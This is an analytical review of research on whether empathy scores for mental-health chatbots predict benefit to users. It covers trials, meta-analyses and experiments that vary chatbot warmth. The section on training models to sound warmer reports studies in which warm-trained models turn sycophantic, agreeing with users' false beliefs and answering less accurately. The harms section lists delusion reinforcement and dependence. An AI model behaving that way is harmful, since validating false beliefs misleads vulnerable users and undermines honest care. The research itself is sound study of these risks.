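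Empathy scores correlated .84 to .87 with several measures of how well the model followed the therapy, so the judge may have scored each session on a general impression. The average also included the scale's expressiveness item, which depends partly on tone of voice, although the simulated sessions had no sound.

### Observers and recipients

Most of these results concern expressed empathy. The table shows who gave the ratings and what they knew.

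| Study | Model | Raters | Were they the recipients? | What they rated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0 | 830 members of the public | No | One reply per scene | Hidden |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | GPT-4 | 556 online participants | No | Pairs of replies | Hidden or shown |
| Wenger and colleagues, experiments 1 to 3 | ChatGPT-4o in the first two | 543 online participants and students | In imagination | One reply at a time | Shown |
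| Wenger and colleagues, experiment 4 | ChatGPT-4o | 140 online participants | Yes | One reply at a time | Shown |
| Psychiatric News | ChatGPT-3.5 | 75 professionals | No | Whole sessions | Hidden |
| *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* | A locally hosted model | Graduate students | No | Whole sessions | Shown |
| Limbic | Four models, with and without added software | 22 clinicians | No | Whole sessions | Hidden |
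| Tahir | Llama-3.2-3b | A fine-tuned model judge | No | Simulated sessions | No human comparison |

The 65 students and Limbic's 227 participants had live conversations, but the competence scores came from people who read the transcripts afterwards. Observers and clients often disagree about human counsellors, so high scores from observers are weak evidence that these participants felt understood.

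Recipients rated single written replies. When the replies were correctly labelled as human or machine, the results ranged from no difference in Yin and colleagues' study to a clear lead for the machine in Wenger and colleagues' first two experiments. The human replies came from strangers who would never hear how things turned out. None of the recipients could rate what a counsellor offers by remembering last week's session.

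## Whether empathy ratings predict benefit from automated therapy

Machine-written replies often score high on empathy, and this seems to be a reason to expect automated therapy to help people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human counsellors who score higher on empathy tend to have clients who improve more.
2. Raters can score a machine's replies on the same scales.
3. Machine replies score high, often higher than replies by people.
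4. So automated therapy should help its users, and systems with higher scores should help them more.

### From human counsellors to machines

The first premise is well supported as a claim about correlation. The pooled correlation is .28, but nobody has shown how much of it is due to empathy itself. The second premise is true in the sense that anyone can apply Carkhuff's levels or EPITOME's components to a chatbot's reply. The third holds for single written replies, but less clearly for whole sessions.

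The correlation between empathy and outcome among human therapists doesn't establish that empathy scores predict how much chatbots help, because it depends on what else varies with the therapists' empathy. Suppose that clients benefit from the therapist's judgement about what to try next, and not from empathy. If judgement correlates .56 with empathy scores and .50 with outcome, empathy scores will correlate .56 × .50, or .28, with outcome. Now suppose a company makes ten chatbots from one language model, each with different instructions about tone. If the chatbots differ in empathy scores but not in judgement, their scores will be unrelated to how much they help. If the warmer instructions also make the model less willing to disagree with users, the correlation could be negative. But if clients benefit from being understood, the more empathic chatbots should do better. A correlation of .28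 among human therapists is compatible with all of these possibilities.

A correlation between empathy and outcome also doesn't determine the overall level of benefit. Suppose that clients improve by 10 points with a human therapist who scores 4 on empathy, and by one more point for each extra point of empathy. A chatbot that scores 6 would produce 12 points of improvement if the same relationship held. It might do worse, because users don't feel obliged to do homework for a program, or better, because they can use it at any hour. If the leading models all score near the top of the scale, the small differences between them will predict little, as happens with therapists whose scores hardly vary.

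The therapeutic alliance predicts outcome about as well in internet-based therapy as face to face, so a defender of the argument could say that the connection does not depend on being in the same room. But internet-based therapy has generally involved a human therapist, so the finding may not apply to automated therapy.

Evidence about machines themselves could support any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

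- Users who feel better understood by a chatbot improve more than other users of the same chatbot.
- Making a chatbot more empathic makes its users improve more.
- Chatbots with higher empathy scores help their users more than chatbots with lower scores.

Someone choosing between products needs to know whether higher-scoring chatbots work better, and no trial of a single chatbot can show that.

### Therabot and later trials

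In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list. According to *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an article on the blog SmarterArticles, symptoms in the Therabot group fell by about 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating disorders.

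These percentages are changes within the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened without treatment. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for that improvement, but people on a waiting list also lack the attention and hope that come with any treatment. Clinicians monitored the conversations, so the results may not apply to unsupervised chatbot use.

Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as people rate their alliance with human therapists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that they felt able to trust and communicate with it to a similar degree. The trial shows that one chatbot can both receive high alliance ratings and reduce symptoms, but it does not show that the ratings and the improvement were connected. Heinz and colleagues do not appear to have reported whether users who rated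 the alliance higher improved more.

The Therabot researchers' own explanations for the chatbot's success do not centre on empathy. According to the Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental-health research, they suggest that it worked because it drew on established therapies, was available whenever people wanted it, and could hold natural, personalised conversations. Only the last explanation concerns how the replies were written, and a reply can be personalised without being empathic.

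*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more than the control group on one of two depression questionnaires, but not significantly more on the other or on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT on any measure, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The study did not measure empathy or alliance. Even if it had, comparing two chatbots could not have shown whether empathy caused a difference in outcome, just as comparing the four psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins could not.

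The largest of these trials produced the most favourable comparison with human help. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Over 12 weeks, average anxiety fell by 0.9 points on a 21-point scale in the chatbot group and rose by 1.2 in each of the other two. More than half of the chatbot's advantage therefore came from the other groups getting worse. Oddly, anxiety rose as much with group therapy as with no treatment, so the result may be weak evidence of how Kai compares with effective human therapy.

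Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as other students. Shoshani and colleagues found that the amount of use statistically accounted for the greater fall in anxiety among students who were lonely, lacked support or were insecure in relationships. Students may have kept using Kai because they felt understood, but the analysis did not test perceived empathy. They may also have used it more because it was already helping.

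Not every trial has found a benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

### Whether alliance predicts improvement

The most direct evidence comes from a Swedish trial of written feedback. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*) studied adults with social anxiety using a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy. Four groups took the course and received feedback on their homework about once a week. A language model wrote the feedback for two groups, and a human therapist wrote it for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and misled the other. A licensed psychologist checked every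 AI message before sending it but never changed one. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth went on a waiting list.

Participants who received feedback rated their alliance every week on a six-item questionnaire. Hlynsson and colleagues divided the treatment into three phases and tested whether alliance in one phase predicted symptoms in the next, after allowing for earlier symptoms. Each extra point of alliance predicted a social anxiety score 0.11 points lower on a 68-point scale (p = .037). Earlier symptoms did not significantly predict later alliance. Higher symptom scores were followed by slightly higher alliance ratings, the opposite of what would be expected if participants rated the alliance higher because they were improving.

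We would expect this pattern if a good relationship helps, but the evidence is weak. The effect was only .07 standard deviations. The analysis combined people who received AI feedback with people who received human feedback, 86 in all, so it cannot show that alliance with a machine predicts improvement. Hlynsson and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say the result would not survive correction for multiple comparisons. Alliance also overlaps only partly with empathy. Hopefulness could again explain both the high ratings and the improvement.

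The feedback made no detectable difference. Participants who received it finished 0.96 points worse than those who had the course alone (95 per cent confidence interval from 4.69 better to 6.60 worse). If feedback adds little to the course, its empathy can't add much either. But only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

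Neither the real source of the feedback nor what participants were told about it significantly affected symptoms or alliance. Before treatment, 74 per cent of applicants had rated human feedback as more credible than AI feedback. Labels that change people's ratings of a single reply may therefore matter less over nine weeks of treatment. However, the deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), participants told that the writer was human averaged 46.5, and those told it was AI averaged 26.5.

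The table summarises what each trial can contribute to the question.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Symptoms | Did empathy or alliance ratings predict improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Therabot or waiting list, 4 weeks | Fell more with Therabot | Alliance rated, but apparently no correlation reported |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | Therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing, 3 weeks | One depression measure better with either chatbot | Neither measured |
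| Shoshani and colleagues | 977 | Kai, group therapy or waiting list, 12 weeks | Anxiety lower with Kai than in either other group | Tested amount of use instead |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | 263 | AI feedback, human feedback, course alone or waiting list, 9 weeks | Similar with AI and human feedback | Alliance did, slightly, with AI and human feedback combined |

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, likewise write that little is known about which therapeutic processes contribute to improvement with chatbots.

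### Pooled results

Meta-analyses of chatbot trials generally find a small benefit for depression. SmarterArticles reports that Sohn and colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials in 2026 and found average effects of 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. Thirty-five of the trials had a high risk of bias. The effects are similar in size to the correlation between empathy and outcome, but they measure the difference in outcomes between people who had a chatbot and people who did not.

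The results for generative chatbots alone are weaker. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials that found an effect of 0.21 for depression (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41) and no significant effect on anxiety. A stricter calculation widened the interval for depression to include zero. The same review found that generative chatbots showed more empathy than rule-based ones but did not produce a better alliance than other conversational programs. So more empathetic replies do not reliably lead users to report a better relationship.

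The measured benefit also depends on the comparison. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found a benefit of 0.41 for depression over inactive or minimal controls. It found no reliable benefit over other conversational programs, but that estimate came from only two comparisons.

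*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, an older meta-analysis published in 2023, compared more and less empathic systems. It pooled 12 comparisons and found that chatbots able to give emotional and empathic responses reduced general distress more than the others did (p = .03). But chatbots that personalised their content also had larger effects (p = .002), and the same products may have had both features, so empathy may not explain the difference. The results of the 12 comparisons also varied little more than would be expected by chance (I² = 7 per cent), which left little variation for empathy to explain.

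### Chatbots that differ only in empathy

A researcher can give one group an empathic chatbot and another group a plainer version, which would be very hard to do with human therapists. In an early example, *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020), participants experienced exclusion on social media and then talked to a chatbot about it. One version said things like "I'm sorry that this happened to you", and the other thanked them for their feedback. Participants who talked to the sympathetic version reported a better mood afterwards than the others did. This is evidence that sympathetic wording can comfort people for a short time, but not that it helps them recover from depression.

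Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to keep the advice the same over a longer period. They built three WhatsApp chatbots to encourage inactive people to exercise, all using GPT-4o and the same core content. They told one not to be empathic and let another reply in the model's usual style. The third had an added component that detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and chose a response based on how health professionals reply to them. Thirteen people used all three versions over six weeks, switching each week.

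Average step counts, confidence and intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between versions. Intention and confidence increased faster with the most empathic version than with the least empathic, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, which would amount to almost half a point over six weeks. But both results were only just significant (p = .031 and .047), and the researchers tested several outcomes. Twenty of the original 33 participants had dropped out or given unusable data.

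The 13 participants gave the three versions similar empathy ratings of 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96. Because received empathy barely differed between versions, we can learn little about its effects from this experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may influence people without their noticing it. That is possible, but the theory would then be about expressed empathy rather than received empathy.

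The largest experiment changed how well understood people felt. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

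People who talked to the warmer versions scored 10.34 points higher on a 0–100 scale of perceived understanding than those who talked to the colder ones. They also found the model more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. They did not find it more helpful, and they felt sadder when the conversations ended. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

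This result counts against the idea that feeling understood by a machine is enough to improve mental health, but the experiment was not a trial of therapy. The participants came from the general public, and many discussed government policy instead of their own lives. The warmer versions' replies also included jokes and claims of personal experience, neither of which is part of empathy as Rogers defined it.

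A real benefit could also have been too small to detect. If ratings of understanding had a standard deviation of 25 points, the increase of 10.34 points would be 0.41 standard deviations. Even if the correlation of .28 in human therapy were entirely causal, that increase would improve health by only about 0.12 standard deviations. A simple comparison between 700 users of warm versions and 700 users of cold ones would detect this improvement about 60 per cent of the time.

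### Training a model to sound warmer

Developers can train a language model to maximise the empathy score that raters give it, which nobody had done with the therapists in the early outcome studies. The model may learn to raise its score in ways that do not help users or that make its answers worse.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies in real conversations with people to make them warmer, while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models factual questions. In their summary, they report error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models, but the average increase was 7.4 points across the main tests and 8.6 points for medical questions.

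The increase was larger in situations that resemble therapy. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, because the warm models agreed with the user more often. In one example, a user who was feeling down thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

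A depressed client might similarly say, "I feel awful. My friends only put up with me out of pity." A reply that sympathised and accepted the belief could reach level 3 on Carkhuff's scale, because it would match the client's feeling and meaning. A cognitive therapist would want to help the client question the belief. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models on questions with definite answers, not on beliefs of this kind, so we can only infer that warm models would make the same mistake in therapy.

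Training can reduce accuracy whatever tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models were about as accurate as the original models, or more accurate. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), using a larger set of conversations. They trained models on either the original replies ("no-tone") or warm rewrites. The table shows how scores changed after each kind of training, with the no-tone result first.

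| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting common falsehoods | −.09, −.09 | −.09, −.06 | −.03, −.02 |
| General knowledge | −.02, −.06 | −.05, −.09 | −.14, −.05 |
| Honesty under pressure | −.16, −.08 | +.32, +.34 | −.26, −.11 |
| Empathy of counselling replies, scored by a model judge | −.22, +.81 | −.91, +.05 | −.36, +.94 |

Accuracy often fell as much when the training conversations had not been rewritten to sound warm as when they had. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, and most of the losses shrank when they used training examples that resembled the tests. Training the models to be warm in every reply still reduced honesty under pressure in all three, by .09 to .23. Training them to be warm only with users who needed emotional support reduced honesty less in two of the models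 and increased it in the third.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether warmth itself causes the errors. In both, some models gave less accurate answers as their replies became warmer, so a higher empathy score does not guarantee a better counsellor. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that developers can avoid much of the loss of accuracy by teaching a model when to be warm.

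### How little testing there has been

Most studies of mental-health chatbots based on large language models have not tested whether the chatbots reduce symptoms. In 2025 Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental-health chatbots published between 2020 and 2024. According to SmarterArticles, only 16 per cent of the studies of chatbots based on large language models tested clinical efficacy, compared with 47 per cent of all 160. The 16 per cent is a share of published studies, although people often quote it as the share of chatbots that researchers have tested. The share of chatbots tested is probably lower, because many of the chatbots people use do not appear in the research.

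The number of reviews can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that many of them covered the same trials yet sometimes reached contradictory conclusions. It also found inconclusive evidence on symptoms and too few comparisons with face-to-face therapy.

Researchers know even less about harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Thirty-two were general conceptual papers, which together listed 22 kinds of harm, including dependence, bad advice and the reinforcement of delusions. Another 29 were empirical studies of chatbots as mental-health support, and many of these tested the chatbots' responses to written cases. Tests of this kind can show that a chatbot gives unsafe answers, but not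 how often real users come to harm.

According to two of the conceptual papers, simulated empathy and validation may lead users to overestimate how much a chatbot can help them. If so, the empathy that users rate highly could itself harm them, for instance if someone with severe depression felt so well understood that they stopped looking for a therapist.

Yesil reports that the 20 trials of generative chatbots contained very little information on safety. Hlynsson and colleagues did ask participants about negative effects. Participants reported an average of 4.4 with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, which was not a significant difference. The most common was increased anxiety. A psychologist had checked every AI message, so the result doesn't show how safe unsupervised feedback would be.

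### A study that could settle the question

To test whether users who feel better understood by a particular chatbot improve more, researchers would not need a very large study. The number of users needed to detect a correlation r with 80 per cent power is approximately

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

where z is Fisher's transformation of r, and 2.80 combines the usual significance level with the desired power. For an r of .28, z is .288 and n is 98. If the true correlation were .20, the study would need 194 users. It would also have to recruit more people than it needed, because many drop out. In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final symptom questionnaire. At that rate, a study would have to start with about 180 users to finish with 98.

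Users should rate the chatbot's empathy early, before most of them have had time to improve, and an interviewer who has not seen the ratings should judge the outcome. Several existing trials were large enough for such an analysis, so adding a short empathy questionnaire to future trials would provide evidence with little extra work.

To test whether more empathic chatbots work better, researchers would need to compare many chatbots rather than study many users of one. Even with perfect measurement, detecting a correlation of .28 across chatbots would take 98 of them. In practice, researchers would estimate each chatbot's benefit from a limited number of users, and the resulting error would weaken the observed correlation. The table assumes that differences between chatbots account for 5 per cent of the variation in outcome.

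| Users per system | Correlation after allowing for error | Systems needed | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .20 | 193 | 3,860 |
| 100 | .26 | 117 | 11,700 |
| Unlimited | .28 | 98 | Unlimited |

There may not be 100 sufficiently different systems to test, because many products use the same few language models.

An experiment would be more practical and would also test whether empathy causes improvement. Researchers could randomly assign users to three versions of a chatbot that gave the same advice in replies of the same length. One version would add neutral remarks, another would add sympathy general enough to suit almost anyone, and the third would accurately state what the user felt and meant. If an empathic version raised received empathy by one standard deviation and the whole correlation of .28 were causal, the study would need about 200 users per version. If the increase were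 only half as large, the study would need about 800 per version. Repeating the experiment with several language models would show whether the result depended on the model.

The researchers should follow users for at least six months and record symptoms, harmful advice and agreement with false beliefs. If users of the accurate version improved more than users who received general sympathy, that would be good evidence that accurate understanding helps. If both groups improved equally, and more than users of the neutral version, a sympathetic manner would be enough.
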